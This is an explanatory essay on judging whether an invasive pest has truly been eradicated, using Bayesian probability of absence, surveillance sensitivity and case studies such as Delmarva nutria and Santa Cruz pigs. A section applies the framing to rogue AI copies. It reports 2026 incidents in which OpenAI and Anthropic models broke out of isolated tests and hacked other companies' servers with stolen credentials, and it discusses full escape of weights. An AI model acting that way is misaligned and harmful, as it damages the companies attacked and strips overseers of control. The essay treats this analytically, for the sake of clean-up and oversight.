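# Confirming absence after removal, from island eradication to rogue AI copies

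## Why finding nothing does not prove that nothing is left

Conservation programmes remove rats, cats, goats, pigs and weeds from islands because these introduced species destroy native plants and animals, many of which live nowhere else. Nearly every programme that goes well reaches a point where the traps have been empty for months, the cameras show only birds, and the dogs find no scent. The manager can keep paying for staff, boats and bait on an island that may already be free of the pest, or can announce that the pest has gone and send everyone home. Empty traps don't prove that the rats have gone, because the traps would also be empty if a pair were living on a cliff where nobody had set one.

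Ecologists use unsuccessful searches like these to calculate the probability that nothing is left. They do this with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. Since the summer of 2026, the same problem has also been relevant to AI security. *AISN #78*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported that models belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, got out of internal tests and hacked other companies (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Whoever cleans up after an event like that eventually has to say whether every copy of the system and every way back in is gone, based mostly on searches that found nothing.

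### What eradication requires

"Eradication" has a stricter meaning in this field than in ordinary speech. Bomford and O'Brien (2020), in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, define it as the "complete and permanent removal of all wild populations from a defined area", achieved by a campaign with a fixed end date. (The online copy is dated 2020, but the two Australian government scientists published their criteria in 1995, and their examples are equally old.) They require an end date because a campaign without one is, in practice, continuing control, which means killing some share of the animals every year indefinitely. *Quantitative decision support for eradication*, a primer on the website of New Zealand's Department of Conservation, gives a shorter definition with the same two parts: removing every individual and preventing reinvasion, the arrival of new animals from outside.

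The work has two phases. In the removal phase, people trap, shoot, poison or uproot the target species. In the confirmation phase, which begins once detections have stopped, they test whether anything survived. The same people often use the same equipment in both phases. Trapping a rat is progress during removal, but during confirmation it shows that the job is unfinished, and the programme returns to removal. A confirmation phase that runs to its end therefore nearly always records zero detections, and the difficulty is judging how strongly those zeros support the conclusion that nothing is left.

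Bomford and O'Brien set three conditions that eradication must meet to succeed. Removal must outpace replacement at every population density, no animals may arrive from outside, and the methods used must put every animal capable of breeding at risk.

Culled populations recover quickly because the survivors have more food and space, so they breed more and die less. Bomford and O'Brien cite annual rates of increase of 86% for feral pigs and 75% for feral goats. At the goats' rate, hunters have to remove about 43% of the herd each year to stop it growing. That may be easy when goats are plentiful, but when only a few are left, each one takes longer to find. The removal rate then drops, and the herd can settle at a low number where killing and breeding balance. Bomford and O'Brien quote the ecologist Graeme Caughley, who complained in 1977 that most attempts at elimination had turned into "unplanned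 and undesired exercises in sustained yield harvesting".

Removing the goats from Raoul Island, a 2,943-hectare island in New Zealand, took 12 years. Survivors of each annual cull learnt to avoid hunters and dogs. As the herd shrank, the vegetation grew back, which gave the remaining goats cover and enough food to double their birth rate. The last five goats cost $10,000 each to remove, and finding and killing the last one took 1,000 hunter-days. Most of those days must have ended without a kill while a goat was still on the island, so finding nothing did not prove that the goats were gone.

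The requirement that all breeding animals be at risk is the most relevant to interpreting empty traps. Some animals avoid traps or refuse unfamiliar food, and if they inherit or learn that habit, trapping and poisoning will remove the bolder animals and leave the cautious ones alive. A programme that then uses the same traps to confirm its success is relying on a method the survivors already avoid. On Kapiti Island, also in New Zealand, managers addressed this problem with possums by combining trapping, poisoning and hunting with trained dogs, so that an animal that escaped one method was exposed to another.

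Three further conditions decide whether eradication is a better choice than continuing control. One is economic and depends heavily on how much weight the planner gives the distant future. In Bomford and O'Brien's hypothetical comparison, a campaign pays for itself over 30 years if future benefits count in full, but not at a discount rate of 10% a year. Another condition is political. When the US Navy set out to shoot the goats of San Clemente Island from helicopters, an animal-welfare group sued, and the navy ended up using non-lethal methods that did not work.

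The remaining condition is that people can detect the animals when few are left. According to Bomford and O'Brien, a programme can use an index, such as catches per hundred nights of trapping, instead of a population count, provided that the index still responds to small changes near zero and reaches zero only when the true population does. Many indices fail the second requirement. For example, the catch rate can be zero all year even if twenty trap-shy rats remain.

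Byrom and Parkes, in *Applying the seven rules for eradication to pest-free New Zealand*, give a later version of the list. They keep the same three critical conditions and explain that the purpose of detection is to find survivors and deal with them before numbers can rise again. They also observe that detection is harder than many people think. Besides the technical problem of choosing the right device, managers face a statistical one, because when they find nothing they still have to estimate the probability that nothing is there.

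### Two ways of being wrong

A manager with empty traps can make two mistakes, which Rout (2017) describes along with their consequences in *Declaring Eradication of an Invasive Species*. The first is to declare eradication while survivors remain. The population then grows unnoticed and does economic and environmental damage, and someone eventually has to start the campaign again. The second is to keep searching an island that is already clear, which uses money and people that could have done more good elsewhere.

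A false declaration harms the seabirds first, then whoever funds the second campaign, and then the next programme that asks the public to believe an announcement. The mistake can go unnoticed for a long time, and the survivors can multiply quickly in the meantime. Two goats increasing at 75% a year would number about 33 after five years and about 540 after ten, ignoring bad luck and the limits of the food supply. Very small populations can die out on their own because the survivors fail to find mates, and a lone billy goat cannot breed. But for most pests, as Bomford and O'Brien say, nobody knows how small a population must be to die out unaided, and in some cases a single fertile pair is enough to rebuild it.

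Needless searching uses up the programme's budget and, less visibly, delays work on other islands. Nobody catches this mistake, because an extra year of trapping on a clear island yields the same empty traps as a justified year on a doubtful one. A false declaration, by contrast, comes to light when a ranger finds fresh droppings. Managers therefore have no record of needless searches from which they might learn that they tend to do too much. This may lead cautious programmes to search too long, while budget pressure may lead others to stop too soon.

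Managers commonly avoid the choice by waiting to see whether the pests reappear. *Start and stop rules in pest eradication*, from Landcare Research, the New Zealand institute that developed much of this work, describes this as the normal practice after aircraft have spread poison bait over a large area. Searching all of it for survivors is expensive. If any pests survived, they breed until they are obvious, and the programme repeats the whole operation. Waiting suits rats, which breed quickly, on an island where the native species can stand another season or two of them. It works much less well for a pest that breeds slowly, hides well, or does its worst damage before anybody notices it.

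### How often eradication has worked

The empty-trap problem matters more because eradication neither succeeds nor fails almost every time. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest global count, drawn from an international database of attempts to remove introduced mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians. It covers 1,550 attempts on 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. Of these, 1,081 succeeded and 146 failed. In another 167 cases the pest came back after removal.

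People usually quote a success rate of 88% from this work. That figure is the number of successes divided by successes and failures combined, leaving out the 167 cases in which the pest reinvaded. Leaving them out is reasonable for measuring whether the killing worked, but for measuring whether the island stayed free of the pest, they should be included, which lowers the rate to about 78%. For rats, which account for more than half of all attempts and 135 of the 167 reinvasions, the rate drops from 88% to 72%. Another 156 attempts fall into none of the three groups, presumably because they were unfinished or nobody recorded how they ended.

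Success rates also differ by species and by place. Attempts to eradicate mice succeed 73% of the time, even with reinvasions left out, compared with 92% for goats, pigs and other hoofed animals. On islands where people live, the rate is 82%. Spatz and colleagues warn that people under-report failures, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

The record gives a manager a starting estimate of the chance of success. Roughly one completed attempt in eight left survivors, so a manager who knows only that baiting on an island is finished can be optimistic, but not certain, that no animals remain. The starting estimate can be higher for a programme with complete bait coverage on a small, uninhabited island than for one that left gaps.

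The recorded successes were also on islands. When Bomford and O'Brien wrote, no campaign had removed a well-established introduced vertebrate from any continent. They attributed much of the difference to immigration, which the sea prevents but a fence only reduces. They also mention a count of 27 "successful" insect eradications in California, 15 of them of the same species, the oriental fruit fly. New flies may have kept arriving, or some of the 15 announcements may have been false and the flies had never left. Counting announcements cannot distinguish between these explanations, and much later work in the field has gone into methods that can.

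### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Much of the trouble with announcements comes from confusing different claims. A programme may have grounds to say that a pest is contained, reduced, absent where people searched, or absent everywhere. Only the last means eradication, but the public tends to assume the pest has been eradicated whichever claim the manager makes.

Calling a pest contained means that it cannot get past a barrier, such as a fence, a channel of water or a strip of land that trappers keep clear, however many animals live behind it. The evidence comes from inspecting the barrier and searching beyond it, and the claim holds only as long as someone keeps doing both. Bomford and O'Brien regard fences and cleared margins as expensive and always at risk of failing.

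A reduced population is the easiest of the four to show, since a falling catch rate is fair evidence for it. Reduction can also be a good outcome. Byrom and Parkes prefer suppressing a pest indefinitely to eradicating it where suppression brings the same benefits more cheaply. But the survivors can still breed, and a goat population cut by 99% could return to its old size in about eight years if growth continued at the rates above.

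A confirmation phase can show only that no animals were detected where people searched, and a search can pass within metres of an animal and miss it. Most of the error comes from inferring that the animals are absent everywhere. Suppose an island has forty valleys and a crew searches thirty-six of them so thoroughly that it could not miss a goat. If one goat survives and is equally likely to be in any valley, there is a 10% chance that it is in one of the other four, and searching the thirty-six again will not reduce that chance. Assuming that every valley is equally likely also understates the risk. Hunters find it hardest to search the places where they found it hardest to kill, so a survivor is more likely to be in one of the four unsearched valleys than the 10% suggests.

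*Start and stop rules in pest eradication* describes a further problem that arises when a search finds a survivor. A survivor in one valley proves that the removal failed, but it does not show whether there are others elsewhere. The manager can treat the whole island again as a precaution or search it all again, and both are costly. Killing the one animal would not justify declaring success, because the manager would know only that the pest was absent where people had searched, not everywhere, and that the programme's methods had already missed at least one animal.

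### Weights, instances and agents

To ask the same questions about AI, we first need to know what has to be removed, and a rogue AI copy differs from a goat in important ways.

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is stored as a file containing an enormous list of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Anybody with the file and powerful enough computers can run the model. Developers save the weights repeatedly during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. One project can therefore leave behind many related files, some of them nearly as capable as the finished model. A running copy of the model is called an instance. A company can run thousands of instances from one set of weights at the same time, and stopping one does not affect the others or the file.

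An agent is an instance with access to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or somebody's email account, which let it take actions over many steps instead of only producing text. The computer scientist Newport writes in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* that people who talk about "AI" going rogue mean agents specifically, and that the incidents of 2026 all involve agents. Shooting a goat removes it, but shutting down an agent does not remove its weights or anything it left on other people's machines.

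The same four claims apply to rogue AI copies with little change. Responders who have cut an agent's internet access can say that it is contained. If they have shut down most of the instances they know about, they can say that they have reduced the number of instances. If they have searched the developer's own servers and found no unauthorised copy, they can say that copies are absent where they searched. The claim that no copy exists anywhere covers every computer in the world that could hold the file, and the developer can inspect very few of those.

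### Breaking out and getting away

How hard it is to support that last claim depends on what has got out. News coverage in 2026 used the same vocabulary for rather different events. In *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) reported on OpenAI models that had got out of a test environment meant to be "highly isolated" and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Hiscott and Hendrycks used the word "escape" in their headline. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, was more guarded in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). It placed three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of its own scale of loss-of-control risk, because in each one a model had crossed the boundaries set for it and acted against real systems without specific authorisation.

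Sourbut (2026) wrote *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* partly to clear up confusion between the types, believing that it leads people to overreact to some and underreact to others. An AI system breaks in when it gains unauthorised access to somebody else's computers, and breaks out when it gets past the limits of the environment where its developer put it. Both had happened by October 2026, when the essay appeared, and Sourbut uses the Hugging Face attack as a running example. In a full escape, the system would also be running beyond its developer's reach.

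A breakout differs from a full escape mainly in where the weights are. In a breakout, an agent can act on computers all over the internet while the model still runs on the developer's hardware. The developer can switch the model off and use logs to work out where the agent went. The clean-up therefore has a boundary, much like an island's shoreline, even if nobody has surveyed all of it. After a full escape, the weights would be on machines that the developer neither owns nor knows about. Switching off the developer's own instances would not stop those copies, and the developer would have no logs showing where to start looking.

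Sourbut wrote in October 2026 that full escapes "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby". Here "hypothetical" can only mean that nobody has reported finding one. An escaped copy that attacked companies would probably be noticed quickly, but one that ran quietly on rented computers, or sat in storage without running, might not be noticed at all. The lack of reports is evidence against a full escape, but as with an empty trap, its strength depends on how likely somebody was to notice one, and nobody has yet measured that.

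## Turning an empty search into a probability of absence

Ecologists routinely estimate surveillance sensitivity (SSe), the chance that the whole search effort, every trap, camera and dog together, would have found the pest if it had been there. To judge whether the pest has gone, a manager also needs a prior, which is the probability, estimated before the search, that the removal had worked. Landcare Research's *Knowing when to walk away* explains the prior as how confident the managers were before they searched, and SSe as how hard they looked. Bayes' theorem combines the two into a probability of absence (PoA).

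### The formula

Suppose crews bait 1,000 islands for rats, and this kind of baiting clears an island 80% of the time. About 800 islands are now free of rats and 200 are not. The crews then search every island, with a 60% chance of finding rats where there are any. They find rats on 120 of the 200 islands with survivors and miss them on the other 80. They also find nothing on the 800 clear islands, which makes 880 empty searches in total. A manager who knows only that an island's search came up empty can put the probability of absence at 800/880, or about 91%.

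The general formula is the same sum with letters. A search can come up empty because the pest has gone, which has probability Prior, or because the pest is there and the searchers missed it, which has probability (1 − Prior) × (1 − SSe). PoA is the share of empty searches that happen because the pest has gone:

PoA = Prior / [Prior + (1 − Prior) × (1 − SSe)]

Multiplying out the denominator and cancelling gives the form that most programmes use:

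PoA = Prior / [1 − SSe × (1 − Prior)]

The formula assumes that there are no false alarms, meaning that a search of a rat-free island never produces a report of rats. Real searches do produce false alarms, for instance when a hiker mistakes one animal for another. The assumption is still reasonable if somebody follows up every report until it is confirmed or ruled out. In a review of statistical methods, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) justify the same assumption this way for veterinary work, where officials have to show that cattle herds are free of a disease. They add that the assumption may fail without confirmatory tests. A confirmed detection ends the calculation, because PoA is then zero.

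The effect of a search is easier to see in odds. The odds of absence are the probability that the pest is gone divided by the probability that it is still there, and an empty search multiplies them by 1/(1 − SSe). An SSe of 0.9 therefore multiplies the odds by 10, and an SSe of 0.6 multiplies them by 2.5. A manager with a prior of 0.5 starts at odds of 1 to 1, and an empty search with an SSe of 0.9 raises them to 10 to 1, which is a PoA of 10/11, or about 0.91. A manager with a prior of 0.8 starts at 4 to 1 and needs an SSe of only 0.6 to reach the same PoA.

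SSe is easy to mistake for PoA, particularly since the two can be almost equal. If a search would find a surviving pest nine times in ten (an SSe of 0.9) and the prior probability of absence is 0.5, an empty search gives a PoA of about 0.91. With a prior of 0.01, the same empty search gives a PoA of about 0.09, which leaves a 91% chance that the pest is still there.

### How hard to search

Before sending anyone out, managers can run the formula backwards. They choose a target PoA and work out the SSe that would reach it. Setting PoA equal to Target and rearranging gives:

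SSe required = (1 − Prior/Target) / (1 − Prior)

With a prior of 0.9 and a target of 0.95, the required SSe is 0.53, so a search that would miss a survivor almost half the time is good enough. Raising the target to 0.99 raises the required SSe to 0.91. This is because going from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles the odds of absence, from 9:1 to 19:1, whereas going from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies them by eleven, to 99:1.

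If the prior already equals the target, the formula gives a required SSe of zero, and the manager could declare success without searching. This is a concern if managers choose priors to suit themselves.

### Searching again

Most programmes search more than once. The PoA after one round becomes the prior for the next, so each empty round raises it further. The table below starts from a prior of 0.5 and uses a first-round SSe of 0.6 in both columns. In the middle column, every survivor has a 60% chance of detection in each round. In the right-hand column, the survivor has a one-in-five chance of being an animal that never goes near the device, and otherwise has a 75% chance of detection in each round.

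| | PoA if every survivor is detectable | PoA if one in five avoids the device |
|---|---|---|
| Before searching | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After round 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| After round 2 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| After round 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The middle column would pass 0.99 after three more rounds. The right-hand column would never pass 0.83, because repeating the search cannot rule out survivors that this device cannot find. Multiplying the odds by 2.5 each time is correct only if each round gives a fresh chance of finding the same animal. A manager who enters three seasons of the same trap into the formula as three independent searches will be overconfident. Changing the method helps more than repeating it. If the third round used a dog with a 60% chance of finding any animal, shy or bold, PoA in the right-hand column would reach 0.91 instead of 0.82.

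New animals may also arrive between rounds. *Spatially explicit surveillance-data model for eradications* (Anderson, Pepper and colleagues, 2021) allows for this by multiplying the last PoA by the chance that nothing has arrived since. If an island had a 10% chance of reinvasion each year, a PoA of 0.94 would drop to 0.85 before the next year's search began.

### Building SSe from a map

The examples so far have assumed a value for SSe. In a real programme, people have to estimate it from records of where they searched, with what, and for how long. Anderson and colleagues lay a grid over the land and estimate, for each cell, how likely the search was to detect an animal whose home range (the area it regularly uses) is centred there. Because animals move around within their home ranges, a camera in one cell can detect an animal that lives mainly in another.

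Two numbers describe how well a device detects a species. The probability of detection in one night by a device at the very centre of the home range is g0. Sigma (σ) is a distance that sets how quickly the probability falls as the device gets further from that centre, and it is larger for animals that roam widely. For a device at distance d:

Chance of detection in one night = g0 × exp(−d²/2σ²)

At a distance of one sigma, the nightly chance of detection is 61% of g0, falling to 14% at two sigma and about 1% at three. Over several nights, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − (1 − nightly chance)^nights. Where several devices or methods cover the same cell, the model multiplies their chances of missing the animal and subtracts the product from 1.

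Cells also differ in how likely they are to hold a survivor. The model therefore uses a relative-risk map, in which a cell with a risk of 10 is ten times as likely to hold the survivor as a cell with a risk of 1. SSe is the risk-weighted average of the cells' detection probabilities.

The calculation can be done by hand for a block of nine cells, each 100 metres square. Suppose the three cells in the northern row are marsh, with a relative risk of 10, and the other six are dry ground, with a relative risk of 1. One camera stands in the central cell for 30 nights. Its g0 is 0.06 and its sigma is 100 metres, the average values that Anderson, Pepper and colleagues (2022) used for cameras in *Confirming the broadscale eradication success of nutria (Myocastor coypus)*. Nutria are large South American rodents that live in wetlands, and a real one would need more room than these nine hectares. The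 last column adds a dog that searches only the three marsh cells and has a 70% chance of detecting an animal centred in any one of them.

| Cells | Distance to camera | Relative risk of each | Camera, one night | Camera, 30 nights | Camera and dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh, corners (2) | 141 m | 10 | 0.022 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Marsh, middle (1) | 100 m | 10 | 0.036 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Dry, centre (1) | 0 m | 1 | 0.060 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
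| Dry, edges (3) | 100 m | 1 | 0.036 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Dry, corners (2) | 141 m | 1 | 0.022 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

If all nine cells were equally risky, the camera's SSe would be the plain average of the 30-night figures, 0.61. But the marsh accounts for 30 of the total risk of 36, so a survivor has an 83% chance of being in the marsh, and the camera is outside it. Weighting by risk therefore lowers SSe to 0.56. Adding the dog in the marsh raises it to 0.83, whereas the same dog work in the southern row would raise it only to 0.59. With a prior of 0.8, a day of dog work raises PoA from 0.90 to 0.96 in the marsh, but only to 0.91 in the dry southern row.

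This makes the risk map both valuable and a source of error. If the map is wrong and the survivor is equally likely to be in any of the nine cells, the SSe with the dog in the marsh is 0.71, not 0.83. For the nutria, Anderson and colleagues assigned a relative risk of 500 to marsh within about 600 metres of a nutria capture or sign from the previous ten years, 50 to other marsh in the same wildlife refuge, and 1 to dense housing. That is sensible, because nutria evidently liked those places. But captures also depend on where trappers went, and any animal that survived years of trapping may have done so by living somewhere else.

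*Quantitative decision support for eradication* gives a shortcut for estimating how many devices are needed to reach a required SSe. It treats each device as if it swept an area of 2π × g0 × σ² every night, which is 0.38 hectares for the camera above. On a 1,000-hectare island, one camera therefore has about a 0.04% chance per night of detecting a single survivor somewhere on the island. With the earlier prior of 0.9 and a 30-night search, a manager would need about 66 cameras to reach a 0.95 probability of absence (an SSe of 0.53) and about 212, more than three times as many, to reach 0.99 (an SSe of 0.91). The shortcut ignores differences in risk and the gaps between cameras, so it is accurate enough for budgeting a search but not for declaring absence.

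### Present at what level?

SSe is the chance of finding the pest if it is present, but finding one of forty rats is much easier than finding a lone rat. Anyone who quotes an SSe therefore has to state the smallest number of animals, or of occupied cells, that the search was meant to detect. Epidemiologists call this minimum the design prevalence.

The camera in the nine-cell block has an SSe of 0.56 if one cell is occupied. If two are, the same camera's chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.56)², or 0.81. A programme that quoted 0.81 would have good evidence against two occupied cells but weaker evidence against one. Programmes that aim at eradication therefore normally set the design prevalence at one occupied cell, the hardest case to detect.

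The design prevalence is an assumption about what to look for, not an estimate of how many animals remain. It also depends on a judgement about what an occupied cell contains. In the nutria work, this was a small group able to breed, such as one male and one female. A lone animal would be harder to find, although it would do less harm. Meletis and colleagues say that anyone claiming freedom from a disease should settle in advance the design prevalence, what counts as a case, which population the claim covers, and over what period. The same advice suits rat eradication, because a team that leaves these open can loosen its standard as the budget runs out.

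### Where the prior comes from

The prior is the part of the method that people trust least. *Quantitative decision support for eradication* lists several ways to get one. Managers can ask experts, singly or in a group. They can use the record of similar attempts, so if 60% of those worked, the average prior is 0.6. They can also simulate the planned removal many times and use the share of runs in which nothing survives. Managers can combine these methods. If they have no information, the paper recommends a range from 0.1 to 0.9 with an average of 0.5.

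None of these is very satisfying. The experts on a particular island are often the people who carried out the removal, and few people judge their own thoroughness well. Simulations depend on assumptions about how many animals take the bait, which is what the manager would most like to know. Past records seem more solid, but they probably overstate the chance that every animal was dead when the first confirmation search began. The rates from Spatz and colleagues, leaving out reinvasions, would suggest a prior of 0.88 for an average island attempt and 0.73 for mice. However, some failures were never reported, and some of the recorded successes may have come only after a search found survivors and the crew went back to remove them.

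An obvious objection is that the prior largely determines the result, and the search only makes an opinion look rigorous. Consider two identical islands where managhave used poison bait against rats. The bait covered all of one island but left large gaps on the other. Crews then search both islands equally hard and find no rats. Suppose the prior probability that the rats are gone is 0.8 for the island with complete coverage and 0.5 for the other.

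| SSe of the search | PoA, complete coverage | PoA, patchy coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

After a moderate search, the same empty traps give a probability of absence of 0.91 on one island and 0.71 on the other, entirely because the priors differ. The priors should differ, because rats in the gaps had no bait to eat, and a method that gave both islands the same answer would ignore the best information available. The objection to using priors is therefore a better argument for choosing them carefully than for doing without them.

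More searching reduces the disagreement, but by less than it appears from the table. The search multiplies both islands' odds of absence by the same number, so the complete island, whose odds were four times better at the start, keeps that advantage. At an SSe of 0.99, both islands look safe, with probabilities of absence of 0.998 and 0.990, but a survivor is still about four times as likely on the patchy island, which would matter to anybody responsible for fifty such islands.

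The probability of absence depends on the prior, even if officials use a test that leaves the prior out. *Calculating the probability of absence using the Credible Interval Value* points out that asking for the probability that a species was absent already involves a Bayesian view, in which a probability can describe how confident someone should be. Somebody who rejects that view can still test a hypothesis. As Meletis and colleagues describe it, the starting hypothesis is that the disease is present at the design prevalence, and officials reject it if the chance that they missed the disease is small enough, say below 5%. This test requires an SSe of 0.95 but no prior. If the removal had only a 1% chance of working, though, an empty search with that SSe leaves a PoA of just 0.17.

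The objection does hold against programmes that report only the final PoA. Suppose two programmes each report a PoA of 0.95. One started with a prior of 0.9 and ran a search with an SSe of 0.53, while the other started with a prior of 0.5 and ran a search with an SSe of 0.95. If a sceptic uses a prior of 0.5 for both, the first programme's PoA drops to 0.68 and the second's stays the same. Publishing the prior and the SSe with the PoA is easy and lets the sceptic do this calculation.

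### The nutria of the Delmarva Peninsula

In the largest test of these methods on a mammal, an eradication programme chose a prior that made absence harder to demonstrate. People brought nutria to the eastern shore of Chesapeake Bay, on the US east coast, in the 1940s, and the animals turned large areas of marsh into open water. The programme began in 2002, removed nearly 14,000 nutria from the 1.7-million-hectare Delmarva Peninsula, and caught the last known one in May 2015.

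Anderson and colleagues asked the programme's staff how likely it was that eradication had succeeded by that point. All of them put the chance at very low to zero, so the model started with a prior of about 0.01. The staff went on searching with dogs, cameras, boats, people on foot and hair snares, which collect fur from passing animals. The model also included sightings reported by the public, with a 3% chance per year that someone would notice and report nutria in any one occupied cell. Public reporting was a weak method, but it covered nearly all of the habitat, most of which the staff were not searching.

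By the end of 2020, searchers had found no nutria for more than five years, and the average probability of absence (PoA) was 0.75. Anderson and colleagues judged this too low to declare success, and forecast that PoA would reach 0.95 in mid-2022 if continued searches found none. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Decades-long Partnership Eradicates Destructive Nutria Rodents from Maryland* (2022), the project announced in September 2022 that Maryland, which contains part of the peninsula, was free of nutria.

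Going from 0.01 to 0.75 changes the odds of absence from 1:99 to 3:1, a factor of about 300. If the staff had chosen a prior of 0.5, the same searches would have given a PoA above 0.99. The low prior therefore mattered a great deal, because it meant more searching was needed before absence could be declared. The factor of 300 reflects both the searching and the assumption that any survivors would have bred and spread, and so become easier to find each year.

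The 0.75 is also less precise than it looks, because experienced staff had estimated many of the model's inputs, which nobody had measured. Anderson and colleagues therefore gave each uncertain input a range instead of a single value, drew 200 random values from each range, and calculated PoA for each of the 200 sets. The 95% interval ran from 0.30 to 0.93, so even its upper end was below the programme's target.

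Repeating a calculation with random inputs takes a lot of computing when it covers a large area and many years. *Analytical Bayesian models to quantify pest eradication success or species absence* (Barnes, Parsa and colleagues, 2022) derives exact formulas that can replace the random draws. The models account for uncertainty about how many animals survived, how fast they breed, and how likely each survey is to find them. Besides PoA, the formulas give the average number of animals that might remain and the chance that a particular survey will be the first to detect the population.

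Suppose the number of survivors follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, with a 50% chance of no survivors, and each survivor has a 60% chance of detection. After an empty search, PoA is 0.76, compared with 0.71 if the only alternative to absence is a single survivor, because a search is more likely to find something when two or three animals remain. Assuming a single survivor is therefore the cautious choice. *Analytical Bayesian approach for the design of surveillance and control programs* (Barnes, Parsa and colleagues, 2023) extends the formulas to programmes that find a few survivors, remove them and search again. In its case study, the formulas matched published results from simulation. Using formulas instead of simulation makes it much quicker to compare search plans, but it does not correct a bad estimate of the detection probability.

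### When there are only dates

When a species may be extinct, usually nobody knows how hard anyone searched for it, and the only evidence is a list of dates on which people saw it. In 1993, the statistician Andrew Solow published a method that uses only these dates. If sightings happened at a steady average rate while the species existed, a long gap after the last one is evidence that it has gone.

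Smith and Solow (2011), in *Missing and presumed lost*, apply the method to the Caribbean monk seal, with reported sightings in 1915, 1922, 1932, 1948 and 1952. They start the record at the 1915 sighting, leaving four sightings, the last of them 37 years into a 96-year period ending in 2011. If the seal had survived throughout, each sighting would have been equally likely to fall anywhere in those 96 years, so the chance that all four would fall in the first 37 is (37/96)⁴, or about 0.022. The general formula is p = (tₙ/T)ⁿ, where tₙ is the time of the last sighting, T is the length of the record and n is the number of sightings.

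This p is the chance of such an early run of sightings if the seal never died out, so it corresponds to 1 − SSe, not to 1 − PoA, the probability that the seal is alive. Getting a probability of extinction from the dates again requires a prior. Solow also gave a Bayesian version, and with even prior odds and every possible extinction date treated as equally likely, it gives a probability of about 0.85 that the seal is extinct, which is much weaker support for extinction than 0.022 suggests.

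The answer also depends heavily on the assumed sighting rate. Smith and Solow show that if the seals were already becoming scarcer, so that sightings would have tailed off anyway, p rises from 0.022 to 0.17 and the evidence for extinction is no longer convincing. They see no sign of such a decline in the record before 1952, but five dates are too few to rule it out. *Bayesian updating to estimate extinction from sequential observation data* warns that the many models built on sighting records can give contradictory probabilities of extinction, and that at least one uses no information on detection or survey effort.

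Relying only on sighting dates is usually a serious weakness for an eradication. Suppose trappers caught rats on the same dates on two islands, then searched one with dogs and cameras for two years and never returned to the other. A method that uses only the dates would give the same result for both islands. The assumption of a steady sighting rate is also badly wrong during a removal phase, when many sightings are kills and each kill makes the next sighting less likely.

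Sighting records are still useful when the inputs to the PoA formula are missing. *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* applies Solow's approach to deciding when to stop searching, because detectability and persistence are often difficult to estimate. This approach suits a weed that farmers report occasionally, or an old campaign whose managers recorded captures but not search effort. A programme that has logged where and for how long its people searched should use that log in the map-based model, which raises the PoA for searches in the right places and shows which cells the crew has not yet covered.

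## Measuring how well a search finds the last survivors

The map-based model converts a log of searches into a surveillance sensitivity, but it needs an estimate of the chance that a camera, a dog or a hunter finds an animal that is there. In the nutria programme, experienced staff estimated many of these figures, and any error in them carries through to the result. Suppose a manager with a prior of 0.5 leaves a camera at the centre of a possible survivor's home range for 30 nights, believing that it has a 6% chance per night of photographing the animal. If no photograph of the animal appears, PoA is 0.86. If the real nightly chance is 2%, the same lack of photographs gives a PoA of only 0.65.

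### Hunting records

The easiest evidence about detection to collect comes from the removal phase, when hunters log their kills and how far they fly or walk. If kills per kilometre fall as total kills rise, the rate of decline shows what share of the remaining animals hunters find per kilometre. Ecologists call this method catch-effort modelling.

Suppose hunters fly three identical rounds over an island and kill 40 pigs, then 24, then 14. Each round yields about 60% as many pigs as the one before, which is what would happen if the island had held 100 pigs and each round had found 40% of those still alive. About 22 should be left. The manager can also use these figures to estimate how much searching it will take to confirm that the pigs are gone. Once the hunters think they have finished, six more rounds would have a 95% chance of finding a lone survivor, provided that it is as easy to find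 as the others were.

Real hunts vary in length, and several methods run at once. Ramsey, Parkes and colleagues (2010), in *Quantifying the success of feral cat eradication, San Nicolas Island, California*, write out a model that allows for both:

Number caught in week i ~ Binomial(Nᵢ, pᵢ)

Nᵢ = N₀ − everything removed before week i

log[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)] = α + β × effort in week i

Here N₀ is the starting population and pᵢ is the chance of catching any one animal in week i. The analyst looks for the values of N₀, α and β that best fit the records. A second method, such as hunting with dogs, gets its own α and β but the same Nᵢ, because traps can't catch a cat that the dogs have already killed. The model assumes that no animals are born, die naturally or arrive during the hunt, and that all animals are equally easy to catch in any given week. According to *Quantitative decision support for eradication*,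 the model usually needs at least three rounds of removal.

The best-known use of the method is on Santa Cruz Island, which covers 25,064 hectares off California. Crews fenced the island into units, trapped feral pigs in baited corrals, shot others from helicopters, and then sent in hunters with dogs. In *Quantifying eradication success*, Ramsey, Parkes and Morrison (2009) used the hunting records to estimate, for each hunting method, how the chance of finding a pig rose with the distance searched. They then calculated how much monitoring would be needed to declare the pigs eradicated.

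The answer depended heavily on the prior unless monitoring exceeded 30 kilometres of flying, or 38 kilometres on the ground, per square kilometre of land. Thirty kilometres per square kilometre means parallel flight lines 33 metres apart, or about 7,500 kilometres of flying to cover the whole island. With less searching, people who disagreed about the prior would also disagree about when to stop. If every kilometre finds the same share of survivors, somebody with a prior of 0.5 needs almost twice as much flying as somebody with a prior of 0.9 to reach a PoA of 0.99.

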